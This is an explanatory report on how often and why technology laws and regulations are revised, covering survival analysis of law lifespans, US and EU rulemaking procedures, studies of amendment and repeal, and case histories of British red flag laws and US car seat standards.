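# How quickly technology rules get revised, and what triggers revision

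## What counts as revising a technology rule, and how is a rule's lifespan measured?

A technology rule is a statute, regulation or binding order that lawmakers wrote for one particular technology, such as a braking standard for cars or a licensing scheme for gene-edited crops. These rules can become outdated because they describe a technology as it was when they were adopted, and engineers keep changing it. Laws on theft or inheritance mostly don't have this problem. Lawmakers sometimes update a technology rule within months and sometimes leave it unchanged for decades. Political scientists and lawyers have studied how long laws last and what prompts their revision, and interest in the question has grown as governments write rules for artificial intelligence.

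Measuring a rule's lifespan in years requires deciding what counts as a revision and how to treat rules that have not yet been revised. Scholars of social policy call the first decision the "dependent variable problem". Béland and Powell, following the policy scholar Martin Seeleib-Kaiser, call for setting a time frame and a test of what makes a change significant before declaring that a policy has changed.

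### The layers of law

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. In the United States both houses of Congress must approve the same text and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each house override a veto. Amending a statute takes the same steps as passing one.

Much of the technical detail is in regulations, which agencies issue under powers granted by statute. A valid regulation binds people and courts just as a statute does. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default steps for issuing one, which the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes. The agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days. After reviewing the comments, it makes any changes it thinks are needed and publishes a final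 rule with a statement of purpose and its replies. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. Most agencies must also send their "significant" rules, once as a proposal and again in final form, to a White House office, which checks the costs, the benefits and the fit with the president's policy.

An agency that wants to amend or repeal a regulation generally has to do all of this again. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) explains that the agency must also give good reasons for the change, address any earlier factual findings that weigh against the change, and consider people who made plans based on the old rule. If the usual procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", the agency can issue an interim final rule at once and take comments afterwards. It can also issue a direct final rule, which takes effect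 on a set date unless somebody files an adverse comment, in which case the agency withdraws it.

An executive order is the president's instruction to the executive branch, and a later president can replace it by signing a new one. Ronald Reagan created the White House review of regulations by executive order in 1981. Bill Clinton replaced the whole order in 1993 but kept much of the review, so the practical change was fairly modest.

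An EU regulation is legislation, closer to an American statute than to an agency's regulation, and it applies directly in every member state. Under the treaty that governs the European Union, a directive binds each member state to a result but lets national authorities choose the form and methods, so one directive leads to many national laws.

To pass or amend either kind, the European Commission (the EU's executive) normally has to make a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have to agree on one text in at most three readings. The first reading has no time limit and takes up most of the time a revision needs. In the second, each institution has three months, with a possible extra month. If they still disagree, a conciliation committee has six weeks to agree on a text. These deadlines seldom matter, because more than 85% of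 laws pass by the start of the second reading, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, often after informal negotiations known as trilogues.

The Commission can change specified details of an EU law more quickly through a delegated act, which needs no new vote on the law. The law itself must grant this power, which covers only "non-essential" elements. Parliament and the Council each have two months, which they can extend, to block the act, and either can revoke the power, according to the Council of the EU's *Implementing and delegated acts*. (Implementing acts help apply a law uniformly and cannot alter it.) A weight limit or a test method can therefore change in months if the drafters put it in an annex open to delegated acts. Otherwise, changing it requires the full legislative procedure.

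Private technical standards are the last layer. Industry associations and standards bodies write them, and a regulator can make one binding by citing it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The standards body may publish a new edition at any time, but in US federal law the citation covers only the edition the agency named. Companies can therefore remain bound to an outdated edition until the agency amends its regulation.

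### The forms of change

The most obvious form of revision is a substantive amendment, which changes who a rule covers, what they must do or when. Correcting a cross-reference does not count. Replacement substitutes a new text for the whole rule, while repeal removes the rule without replacing it. Congress can cancel an agency's regulation by ordinary statute or through the Congressional Review Act, which provides a fast-track procedure and bars the agency from reissuing the rule in substantially the same form.

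It can be hard to tell whether a new rule is an old one reinstated. In 2017 Congress used the Congressional Review Act to overturn a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requirement to report data breaches. The act bars an agency from reissuing an overturned rule in substantially the same form, but in 2024 the FCC adopted a reporting requirement again. A three-judge panel of a federal appeals court found no violation. In July 2026 the full court agreed to rehear the case, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *In WLF Victory, Sixth Circuit Agrees to Reconsider Case* (2026), a press release from a group that opposes the panel's ruling. Anyone measuring the rule's lifespan has to decide whether the 2024 requirement is a new rule or a continuation of the old one, and the judges disagree on a very similar question.

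Postponing a rule is a substantive amendment because it changes when people must comply, and US courts have held that delaying a published rule is tantamount to amending it. Any count of revisions should still list postponements separately, because they leave the duties themselves unchanged. Many rules can also be postponed at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking* recounts that the first Trump administration told agencies to delay by 60 days the rules that the Obama administration had published but that had not yet taken effect.

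Vacatur is a court's cancellation of a regulation, and it usually brings the earlier rule back. A court may vacate a regulation that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's powers, violates a constitutional right or was issued without a required procedure. Chief Justice John Roberts has suggested that vacatur was routine on his former court. The Justice Department argues that a court may only disregard an unlawful regulation for the parties in the case, and a 2025 Supreme Court ruling against nationwide injunctions lent that argument some support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025). In October 2026 the government asked the Supreme Court to settle the question, in the case tracked by Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (2026). If the government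 wins, a regulation could stop applying to the company that sued but still apply to its competitors, so it would have no single end date.

A rule can change while its wording stays the same. In a reinterpretation, an agency or a court reads the same words in a new way. Agencies can do this quickly because they can issue interpretive guidance without notice and comment, and a researcher who only compares texts will miss it. A rule expires when it reaches an end date set in a sunset clause. A review clause requires an evaluation but leaves the rule in force.

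A rule can also change through drift, when new technology changes what the rule does while its text stays the same. The idea comes from research on the welfare state, where the textbook case is a minimum wage that inflation erodes because no legislature raises it. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, distinguish drift from conversion, in which officials put an existing rule to new purposes, often by reinterpreting it, and from layering, in which they add a new rule on top of the old one and so change how the old one works. Unlike conversion and layering, drift happens without anyone acting. This suits people who gain from the outdated text, because blocking an update is easier and less visible than winning a vote. Galvin and Hacker expect more drift where parties are polarised, where many bodies hold a veto and where rules lack automatic updating such as indexing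 to inflation.

### One invented rule, five counts

Suppose an aviation agency adopts a Delivery Drone Rule in January 2010. Operators of drones heavier than two kilograms need a licence and must keep the drone in sight. In January 2011 the agency fixes a misnumbered paragraph. In 2012 it puts off the licensing date by a year. In 2014 it issues guidance that watching through a camera counts as keeping the drone in sight. In 2017 it lowers the weight limit to one kilogram, and in 2019 a court vacates that amendment, so the limit goes back to two. In 2022 the agency scraps the rule for a new one on all autonomous aircraft. A study that closes at the end of 2025 could report any of these results:

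| What the study counts | Revisions | Years to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Every published change to the text, corrections included | 5 | 1 |
| Changes of substance, including postponement and vacatur | 4 | 2 |
| The same, plus reinterpretation | 5 | 2 |
| Changes to coverage or duties by the agency's own amendment or replacement | 2 | 7 |
| Replacement or repeal only | 1 | 12 |

Every row in the table is accurate, yet the rule's life before its first revision ranges from one year to twelve. Two rows each show five revisions, but not the same five. The 2010 text and the text in force in 2021 are almost identical, although the agency and a court disputed the weight limit in between. Drift appears in no row because it has no date. If light drones took over most deliveries during the 2010s, most operators were flying without a licence by the end of the decade, and that may have mattered more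 to the public than anything in the table.

Measuring a rule's lifespan also requires choosing a start date, and the date of adoption is usually the safest. EU laws enter into force on the date their text sets or, if it sets none, on the twentieth day after publication, but their duties begin on a separate date of application, as the Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024) explains. American effective dates are not always reliable. For 119 of the 462 major rules that agencies issued between January 2021 and January 2025, the published date did not comply with the 60-day wait that the Congressional Review Act requires, according to GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors.

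### Hazard, half-life and censoring

Medical statisticians developed survival analysis to measure lifespans when some subjects are still alive. The same methods apply to laws with little trouble. A law's lifespan is measured from adoption to first revision, just as a patient's is measured from diagnosis to relapse or death.

The central quantity is the hazard, the chance that a rule not yet changed will be changed in the next month or year. Only rules that are still unchanged enter the calculation. Take a thousand rules adopted on the same day, and suppose the hazard is 5% a year. Lawmakers revise 50 rules in the first year, which leaves 950. In the second year they revise 5% of those 950, which leaves about 902, and after the third year about 857 remain. With a constant yearly hazard *h*, the share still unchanged after *t* years is

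(1 − *h*)^*t*

The half-life is the time by which half of the group has been changed. Setting the expression equal to one half and solving gives

*t* = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *h*)

A 5% annual hazard gives a half-life of about 13.5 years, and a 10% hazard gives about 6.6. (Dividing 70 by the percentage gives a rough estimate.) After 20 years, 36% of rules with a 5% hazard would still stand as adopted, compared with 12% of rules with a 10% hazard. The average wait is longer than the half-life, 20 years for a 5% hazard, because a few rules last a very long time. Survival times in medicine are skewed in the same way, which is why *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) reports medians and not means.

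Studies end before every rule has changed. A rule that is still unchanged on the closing date is censored, meaning that its true lifespan is longer than the observed one by an unknown amount. *Survival analysis (Kaplan-Meier curves)*, a teaching article for clinicians, shows how to count each censored case only for as long as it was observed. Its example is a small table of ten cases, which can be read as ten rules. In the first period, one rule changes and two drop out of view, perhaps because they were adopted late and the study ended before they could be followed further. Seven enter the second period, when one changes and one drops out. Five enter the third, when one changes and one drops out. The estimated share unchanged is the product of the shares that came through each period, 9/10 × 6/7 × 4/5, or about 62%. Excluding the four rules that dropped out would give 50%, and treating them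 as unchanged to the end would give 70%.

The method assumes that rules which drop out are just as likely to change as those that stay. This assumption can fail for laws. For example, a researcher timing agencies' amendments might censor any rule that a court vacates. If courts tend to vacate rules that agencies were about to amend anyway, the remaining rules will look more durable than the whole group was.

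### Two traps

Averaging how long well-known revisions took can badly understate how long rules last, because it leaves out the rules that have not been revised. Of the thousand rules with a 5% hazard in the example above, lawmakers revise about 401 within ten years, at an average age of about five years. A historian who studied only those 401 would report a five-year cycle, although the half-life of the whole group is 13.5 years.

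Leaving out cases where nothing happened has changed conclusions on real data. Corder's *Duration models*, a set of course notes, covers how quickly US states ordered residents to stay at home in 2020. Eight states never did. Without those eight, party control of the state government had no statistically significant link to speed. When they were included, with the last day of observation as a crude stand-in for the order date, the model predicted 51 days before an order in states where Republicans held both the governorship and the senate, against 9 to 12 days elsewhere. Case studies of famous laws also leave out cases where nothing happened.

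A rule's age is just as misleading as proof that the rule is obsolete. If the hazard is constant, a thirty-year-old rule is exactly as likely to change next year as a new one. If rules wore out like machine parts, the hazard would rise with age. Corder tested that idea on federal loan programmes and found that the risk of termination rose for about ten years and then fell almost to zero. The next section covers the measured hazards of laws themselves.

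A falling hazard does not show that individual rules become less likely to be revised as they age, either. Suppose half of all rules have a yearly hazard of 20% and the other half 2%, and these hazards never change. The hazard for the whole group is 11% in the first year. After ten years, most of the high-hazard rules have been revised, and the hazard among the remaining rules is about 4%.

Obsolescence is a separate question, because an old text may still cover everything its drafters meant it to cover, while one adopted three years ago may already miss most of the market. Assessing it requires measuring drift directly, which in the invented case means finding what share of delivery drones still weighs more than two kilograms. This is laborious, and Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015), in *Reassessing Policy Drift*, warn that a concept built around inaction that is hard to see "sets a high bar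 for empirical scholarship".

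## How long do laws and regulations of any kind last before they are changed?

Legislatures often amend a law within a few years of passing it and seldom repeal it outright, while an agency's regulations can go unchanged for decades. The evidence comes from a handful of studies, mostly by political scientists using survival analysis. The studies cover different countries and periods and count different events as a change, so an average of their figures would mean little.

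### First amendments in Europe

Brenner and Fazekas (2021), in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift*, followed the laws that the parliaments of France, Hungary, Italy and the UK passed between 2006 and 2012. They use "legislative drift" to mean later majorities altering a law, not a law falling behind the technology it covers. They collected the laws and their amendment records from official websites and, for Italy, from an academic archive. They tracked each law from the month it was published until parliament first amended it or the study period ended in December 2012. The main analysis covers 2,660 laws, of which 591 were amended. The other laws, more than three-quarters of the total, are censored, meaning that the data don't show how long they lasted before any amendment.

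In all four countries, the monthly chance that an unamended law would be changed was highest in its first 20 to 30 months, then fell steeply and levelled off. That chance was more than twice as high in Britain as in the other three countries.

Brenner and Fazekas give no half-life, but their totals allow a rough estimate. They observed the laws for a combined 90,780 months and recorded 591 first changes, which implies a hazard of about 0.65% a month, or 7.5% a year. If that hazard were constant, the half-life would be just under nine years. The true half-life is probably longer, because the hazard had already dropped by the third year, but it can't be determined from this data because no law was observed for more than seven years.

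Counting later amendments as well as first ones, Brenner and Fazekas recorded 1,763 changes, roughly three for every law that changed at all. The monthly risk of any change stayed largely flat as laws aged, even though the risk of a first change fell. The most likely explanation is that some laws are amended repeatedly while most of the others stay as they are. As the previous section showed, such a mixture is enough to make the risk of a first change fall.

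The authors' main interest was in impact assessments, which are official estimates, made before a law is adopted, of whom it will affect and at what cost. To separate their influence from that of other factors, they used a Cox proportional hazards model:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline hazard that varies with the law's age *t*. Each *x* is a feature of the law or its circumstances, such as its length or whether it had an impact assessment, and each β is the estimated weight of that feature. The hazard ratio is exp(β). A ratio of 0.58 for impact assessments means that, at every age, a law with an assessment has 58% of the hazard of an otherwise similar law without one.

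Assessed laws had an estimated 32 to 42% lower hazard of being changed (hazard ratios of 0.58 to 0.68), depending on which other features the model included. Longer laws changed sooner, with the hazard rising about 0.8% for each extra thousand words. Each additional percentage point of economic growth was associated with a hazard about 4.5% lower.

Brenner and Fazekas do not claim that the assessments caused the stability. Governments did not choose at random which laws to assess, and they can exempt emergency measures. A law written in a hurry may need fixing whether or not anybody assesses it first. Assessments also do not guarantee stability. The UK assessed 48% of its laws, the highest share of the four countries (Hungary assessed 2.5%), yet its laws had the highest hazard of amendment. Another limitation is that the study counts every amendment equally, so a postponed deadline ends a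 law's unamended life just as a rewritten chapter does.

According to Brenner and Fazekas, *EU law revisions and legislative drift* (Borghetto and Mäder, 2014) also found that the risk of revision was highest in an EU law's first ten years, and that shifts in ideology made revision more likely.

### Amendment, repeal and termination in the United States

Most of the research concerns the US Congress. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied why Congress amends some significant laws soon after passage and leaves others in their original form. They found that laws made by politically mixed coalitions were less durable than laws made by strong, unified ones, which are better able to entrench the policies they want. A later project by Maltzman likewise found that laws were amended sooner if they passed under divided government, when no single party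 controls the presidency and both houses of Congress, according to its report on Grantome, a database of research grants.

Jordan Ragusa, a political scientist at the College of Charleston, found nearly the opposite when he looked at repeal. Laws passed under divided government were more durable, but only over a long enough period. *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010), his article for the website LegBranch, describes the work. He took a standard list of landmark laws enacted between 1951 and 2006 and used a legal database to record when Congress formally repealed any provision of each one.

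Brenner and Fazekas interpret the American studies as showing that laws passed by a unified government are more stable for the first few years and less stable after that. In most of their own European models, each extra percentage point of seats held by the largest governing party was associated with a 4 to 6% higher hazard of a law being changed, though Italy and the UK account for much of this. The strength of the majority that passed a law is therefore a poor guide to how long the law will last.

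In Ragusa's data, the risk of repeal rose for about five Congresses, or ten years, and then fell for the rest of a law's life. Brenner and Fazekas compare this with their own data, in which the risk of amendment peaked at 20 to 30 months, and conclude that laws settle down sooner in Europe than in the United States. That comparison is weak because they counted any amendment to any law, while Ragusa counted only repealed provisions in landmark laws. Their study also stopped after seven years, so it could not have found a peak at ten.

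Repealing a provision is also a much smaller event than repealing a law. In 2010 Ragusa used his model to forecast the fate of the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that Congress had passed that March. He put the chance of at least one repealed provision in the next Congress at 52% if Republicans won only the House of Representatives, and 59% if they won both chambers. As he pointed out, the size of the law drove these numbers. He estimated that it had 1,300 separate provisions. If each provision had the same independent chance *p* of repeal, the chance that at least one would go is

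1 − (1 − *p*)^1300

If this equals 52%, *p* is less than 0.06%. So the model could predict that a repeal was more likely than not and still imply that almost every provision would survive.

Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, counted only major repeals. No government publication lists these, so they searched historical newspapers and reference works (*When Does Congress Repeal Legislation*, LegBranch). They found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. These include the repeal of the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s and of several New Deal statutes in the 1990s. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended. Repeals came in bursts, mostly when a party was united and had just regained power after a long time in the minority.

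Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* reports that laws are most likely to be repealed in the first ten years after passage, and that the probability then drops sharply. It attributes the drop to entrenchment, meaning that the people who benefit from a law organise to defend it. Entrenchment may well be part of the explanation, but the drop alone cannot establish it, since the same pattern would appear if some laws were more vulnerable than others from the start.

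*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) traced which federal domestic programmes survived among those set up between 1971 and 2003. Programmes were more likely to end if the partisan make-up of government had changed since their creation, and less likely to end when a strong economy brought in more tax revenue. The risk was greatest in the first ten years, in line with what Corder found for federal loan programmes. The end of a programme does not always mean the repeal of its statute, because Congress can cut off a programme's money and leave the text that created it on the books.

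### What a narrow vote changes decades later

A law can last a long time because nearly everyone agrees with it, in which case the original vote made little difference. Measuring how much the vote itself mattered requires knowing what would have happened had it gone the other way. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff estimated this in *Persistence in policy* (2023), using more than 800 U.S. state policies put to close referendums since 1900.

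His method is a regression discontinuity design. Suppose one proposal wins 50.4% of the vote and another wins 49.6%, and each needs half to pass. Bad weather or a few misprinted ballots could have reversed either result, so passage is close to random among very close votes, though not among votes in general. If the proposals that barely passed and those that barely failed differ decades later, he can attribute the difference to passage.

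In symbols, let *X* be the vote share minus the share needed to pass, and let *Y*ₜ equal 1 if the policy is in force *t* years after the vote and 0 if it is not. The effect of passage is the jump in the average of *Y*ₜ at the threshold:

effect(*t*) = lim(*x*↓0) E[*Y*ₜ | *X* = *x*] − lim(*x*↑0) E[*Y*ₜ | *X* = *x*]

The first term is the share of barely successful policies in force after *t* years, and the second is the same share for barely defeated ones. The design fails if campaigners can precisely control the result, for example by stuffing ballot boxes with just enough votes to win. Otherwise, voters' attitudes should be about the same whether a policy barely passed or barely failed.

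Freitas-Groff looked at votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold and checked whether each policy, or a version of it, was in force in later years. Passing narrowly raised a policy's chance of being in force by more than 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and even 100 years. After 100 years, just under 80% of the narrowly approved policies were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrowly rejected ones. The gap shrank over time, in large part because some rejected proposals passed at a later attempt, usually within the first few years or decades. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) applied the method to local votes on land conservation and found that campaigners were similarly persistent. Towns that narrowly rejected a proposal went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums on the subject than towns that narrowly approved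 one.

Freitas-Groff argues that such marginal decisions last because public attention fades. A question reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to normal, and few people care enough to reopen the question. Consistent with this, policies that affected more people or had received more news coverage before the campaign were less persistent. He found no sign that voters changed their minds after living with a policy, or that policies built up their own support over time.

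This is hard to reconcile with Ragusa's entrenchment argument. Organised beneficiaries could explain why approved policies survive, but a rejected policy has no beneficiaries, and more than 60% of the rejected ones were still not in force a century later. Fading attention explains both patterns. Each account may still hold in its own setting, since federal spending laws create richer and better organised beneficiaries than most state ballot measures do.

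The 40-point effect doesn't measure how often a law's text changes, because a policy counts as in force as long as some version of it remains, even if the state has amended it ten times. It is also unclear how far the result extends to decisions that were never close. In one of Freitas-Groff's simulations, persistence after a century was about a quarter smaller for proposals with more than 55% support, because those would probably have passed eventually anyway. He found that proposals defeated in Congress often became law later in a weaker form. He found the same for taxes, where legislators can settle on a lower rate.

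### Regulations that nobody has edited

Elections and budgets bring statutes back to legislators' attention. Many agency regulations are not revisited this way, and a widely quoted figure suggests that they go unchanged for much longer. In 2020 the US Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees drug safety and public health insurance among other things, reported that 85% of the regulations it had created before 1990 had never been edited. It used the figure to argue that its regulations should expire unless officials reviewed them.

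The department got the number from what it called an AI-driven analysis of its own regulations. The analysis also found nearly 300 cross-references to provisions that no longer existed, so in many places officials had not made even the simplest corrections.

Taken at face value, the figure implies that regulations are rarely changed. A regulation from before 1990 was about 30 years old or older by the time of the report. If 85% of a group is still unchanged after 30 years, and the chance of change is constant, each regulation has about a 0.5% chance of being changed in a given year. That is roughly a fourteenth of the European rate for statutes, and at that rate it would take close to 130 years for half the group to change.

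An analysis of the rules still on the books can make old regulations seem to change less often than they do, because it leaves out those the department has already repealed. Suppose the department issued 1,000 provisions before 1990, later repealed 400 of them, and edited 90 of the remaining 600. A computer analysis of the current text would find that 85% of the old provisions had never been edited, although the department had repealed or edited 49% of the original 1,000.

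The 85% figure also depends on what counts as one regulation. The department's expiry plan treated each section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of agency rules, as a separate regulation. If the 85% figure uses the same definition, a rule with 20 sections, three of which the agency has amended, would count as 85% unedited, even though the rule has changed for the companies bound by it. Many sections also contain definitions or statements of purpose that seldom need editing.

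So the rate at which whole rules change must be higher than 0.5%, perhaps much higher. The figure is still good evidence that a large amount of regulatory text from before 1990 remains in force exactly as the department first wrote it. The procedure for amending a regulation gives agencies a reason to leave such text alone.

### Amended early, seldom repealed

How long the Affordable Care Act lasted before it changed depends on the definition of change. President Obama signed it on 23 March 2010, and Congress amended it through a companion act a week later, so it would have changed in its first month on Brenner and Fazekas's definition. In April 2011 Congress repealed section 9006, which required businesses to file tax forms on suppliers from whom they bought more than $600 of goods. That counts as a repeal under the definition in Ragusa's study of landmark laws. In 2017 Congress cut the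 penalty for going without insurance to zero, a substantive amendment to one of the act's central requirements. The Republican majority failed to repeal the whole act that year, so it would not appear on a list of major repeals and would count as still in force under Freitas-Groff's test.

Ragusa's account of legislative bargaining explains much of the gap between amendment and repeal. When legislators write or amend a law, they can adjust its terms and trade favours until they have enough votes. A straight repeal offers only two outcomes, the present law or the situation before it, so its sponsors have little to bargain with. Repeal also tends to hurt a small group who fight hard to keep what they have, while its benefits are spread thinly across everyone else. The party that passed the law usually resists too, because repeal would be a victory for its rivals. Ragusa and Nate Birkhead sorted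 60 years of bills in Congress into new laws, amendments, reauthorisations, spending bills and repeals. Repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber, even after allowing for other features of the bills.

Statutes often change within a few years, but they usually stay in force for decades. Regulations may stay exactly as written, at least in the text of individual sections.

### Where technology rules fit

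None of these samples isolates technology rules, and there is reason to doubt that any of the results apply to them. The European study includes every kind of statute but no agency regulations. The lists of landmark laws favour politically important ones, so a contested tax act is more likely to appear than a braking standard. The health department's count includes rules on drugs and medical devices, but its headline figure combines them with rules on other subjects such as benefits. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence across broad policy topics, but he had too few votes on any single policy to say whether, for example, pollution rules differ.

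Technology rules could plausibly change more or less often than the average law. New products give companies and regulators reasons to reopen a rule, which should make revision more likely. However, few voters follow the details of technical standards, and if Freitas-Groff is right about attention, the rules that get the least of it should last longest. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the technology and on the layer of law that contains the rule, and an average over all laws doesn't show either one.

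## How often have car rules been revised, and what prompted it?

Cars have had their own rules for longer than most technologies. Legislatures and agencies often extended a car rule to more vehicles within a few years, but they left central requirements unchanged for decades despite repeated calls to revise them.

### The red flag law

Britain passed its first law on self-propelled road vehicles in 1861. It covered traction engines, heavy steam machines that hauled loads and pulled ploughs, and set speed limits of 10 miles an hour in the country and 5 in towns. It also let people who found the engines dangerous or a nuisance apply to the government for a daytime ban in their area. According to John Agnew, who has studied the dispute, these bans made farm work increasingly hard from 1862 because ploughing engines could not travel by road between fields in daylight.

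Campaigning and lobbying over the bans led to the Locomotives Act 1865, better known as the red flag law. It cut the speed limits to 4 and 2 miles an hour. It also required someone to walk 60 yards ahead of the engine with a red flag, warn riders that it was coming, and signal the driver to stop if a horse looked likely to panic. The act came partly from complaints that the previous law was too hard on engines, though motorists later remembered it as an attack on their machines.

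The next revision took 13 years and several attempts. Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, shows that the Earl of Dunmore proposed replacing both acts with a single new one in 1871. A committee of MPs also recommended a single act in 1873. Hansard records a minister telling the Commons in 1877 that the government had drafted a bill but had no parliamentary time for it, and that one of the two existing acts was about to expire. A few weeks later a backbencher, Colonel Chaplin, brought in his own bill.

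Chaplin told MPs that no law on such fast-changing machinery could last for all time. He called the flag useless and cited evidence that it frightened the horses it was supposed to protect. Opponents complained about broken roads and bridges, and one pointed out that 12 of the 15 witnesses before the 1873 committee had an interest in making or promoting the engines, according to Hansard. Farmers also wanted change. The Royal Agricultural Society had petitioned the government to allow steam power in country districts, as an MP recalled in Hansard that February. UK Parliament's *Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878* dropped the flag in England and cut the walker's distance to 20 yards.

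By the 1890s the law, which Parliament had written for ten-ton engines, was keeping light cars off the road, a clear case of drift. Its definition of a locomotive covered any vehicle that moved by steam "or other mechanical power", and the courts applied it to everything that neither a horse nor a person's legs propelled. Lord Harris, who introduced a reform bill in the Lords in 1896, said that even a motorised tricycle legally needed three attendants, one of them walking in front with a flag (Hansard).

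Harris said "pressure" on the current and previous governments had led to the bill. Much of it came from people who wanted to make or drive cars. Harry Lawson, a company promoter, had bought the British rights to Daimler's engine patents, and Sir David Salomons, who founded an association for self-propelled traffic, advised officials on what the new law should say. The inventor John Henry Knight had also tested the old law with his small petrol car. Police stopped his assistant while he was driving it in October 1895, and magistrates fined both men.

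Henry Chaplin, the minister in charge of the bill in the Commons, argued for it on trade grounds. He said Britain was behind France and America, foreigners held the main patents, and a new industry could employ many people and carry farmers' produce cheaply. Opponents worried about horse breeding and about who would pay to mend the roads, especially since the Lords had doubled the weight limit from two tons to four (Hansard). Harris and Chaplin described the flag as a current legal requirement, but Parliament had removed it for England 18 years earlier. Some counties had kept it through local bylaws.

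The UK's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* freed vehicles under three tons from the old restrictions. During the debate, the former minister Anthony Mundella had asked MPs not to fix speeds or wheel widths in the statute, so that officials could adapt the rules as the invention developed. Parliament gave a government department the power to make regulations but wrote a maximum speed of 14 miles an hour into the act, and it had to pass the Motor Car Act of 1903 to raise that limit.

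### The American system

The United States adopted national car standards much later. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed carmakers for designing dangerous cars. In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required the federal government to set minimum safety standards for new vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the transport department, now writes these standards. Those numbered in the 100s deal mainly with avoiding crashes, and those in the 200s with protecting people during a crash.

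The 1966 act requires every standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms, so that a manufacturer can tell from a repeatable test whether a car complies. Courts have read "practicable" to include cost as well as engineering. NHTSA therefore has to show that a harm exists, that a design can reduce it at a reasonable price and that a laboratory can measure the result, both when it issues a standard and when it amends one.

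Anyone can petition NHTSA to write or amend a standard. By law the agency has 120 days to grant or deny the petition, but a grant only commits it to start work. It can still decide years later to leave the rules unchanged.

The agency can also deal with a dangerous car through a recall. If a model has a safety defect, the manufacturer must notify the owners and fix the cars free of charge, even if the cars meet every standard. Recalls are much easier to defend in court than new rules. For a recall, NHTSA has to show that a part fails in a significant number of cars, while for a standard it has to predict costs and benefits for a whole industry. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that this difference pushed the agency away from rulemaking during the 1970s. Judges had struck down or delayed several of its standards, including much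 of one on truck brakes in 1978, but had mostly supported its recalls. Congress strengthened the recall system after the Firestone tyre failures of 2000.

A recall can achieve part of what a new rule would. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because its Autopilot driver-assistance system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was a software update with more warnings. No federal standard specified how such a system must monitor the driver, and the recall did not create one, so other carmakers had no new duty. Counting amendments to the standards therefore shows how often the rules change but understates how often the government makes carmakers change their products.

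### Seat strength

Standard No. 207, on seats, has barely changed in substance since February 1967. It requires the back of a seat to withstand a rearward turning force of 373 newton-metres. The agency took most of the standard from a voluntary industry practice of 1963 and never explained why it chose a different figure, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Seating Systems* (2024). A notice of December 1971 extended the standard to trucks, buses and other passenger vehicles but left the figure unchanged.

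Criticism began almost at once. In 1969 Derwyn Severy, a crash researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, recommended that seats withstand 11,300 newton-metres, about 30 times the legal minimum. When a car is hit hard from behind, a weak seat can fold backwards, and the person in it may slide out under the belt or strike a child in the back seat.

In February 1974 Carl Nash of the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned for a crash test of seats, and NHTSA proposed one the next month. The test would have struck cars from behind with a moving barrier and allowed seat backs to rotate no more than 45 degrees. The agency then paid for experiments on rigid and yielding seats, but the results were inconclusive. In 1978 it included the proposal in a list of 13 unfinished projects it planned to drop. No one commented, and it ended the project in 1979.

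Two engineers, Kenneth Saczalski and Alan Cantor, restarted the argument over seat strength with petitions in 1989. Saczalski wanted the minimum raised 17-fold. NHTSA granted both petitions, asked for comments and spent more than a decade on testing. General Motors and Ford opposed stiffer seats, arguing that real crashes did not show a need and that a yielding seat absorbs energy. Mercedes-Benz, which already designed its seats to limit how far they folded, supported an upgrade. NHTSA ended the project in November 2004, saying that more research was needed and that it expected no action in the near future (Federal Register, 2004). It also noted that rear impacts caused less than 2% of moderate-to-severe injuries.

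A stiffer seat may protect the few people in severe rear crashes but cause more whiplash among the many people in mild ones. NHTSA cites estimates of more than 100,000 neck injuries a year from rear impacts, whereas at most about 1% of rear impacts cause a serious injury. Scientists still do not fully understand how whiplash happens, which makes it hard to write an objective test that balances the two risks.

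The old figure also matters less than it seems. Standard No. 202, on head restraints, requires the restraint to withstand a force of 890 newtons, and that force passes into the seat back. Since the 2004 revision of that standard, the turning force on the seat works out as:

890 × (0.8 − 0.065) ≈ 654 newton-metres

The brackets give the height in metres at which the force acts. This is 75% more than No. 207 requires, and modern seats are many times stronger than it requires. But the 1967 figure still had some effect in court. In 1998 a petitioner complained that defendants were citing compliance with it to defend their seat designs, and asked the agency to suspend the standard until the agency could improve it.

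Saczalski and Cantor petitioned again in 2014 and 2015. In November 2021 Congress gave the department two years to publish an advance notice, a request for information that precedes a proposal, on updating No. 207. NHTSA published it in July 2024, about eight months late, and in it granted the two petitions in part. Congress required a final rule only if the department finds that the rule would meet the criteria in the 1966 act.

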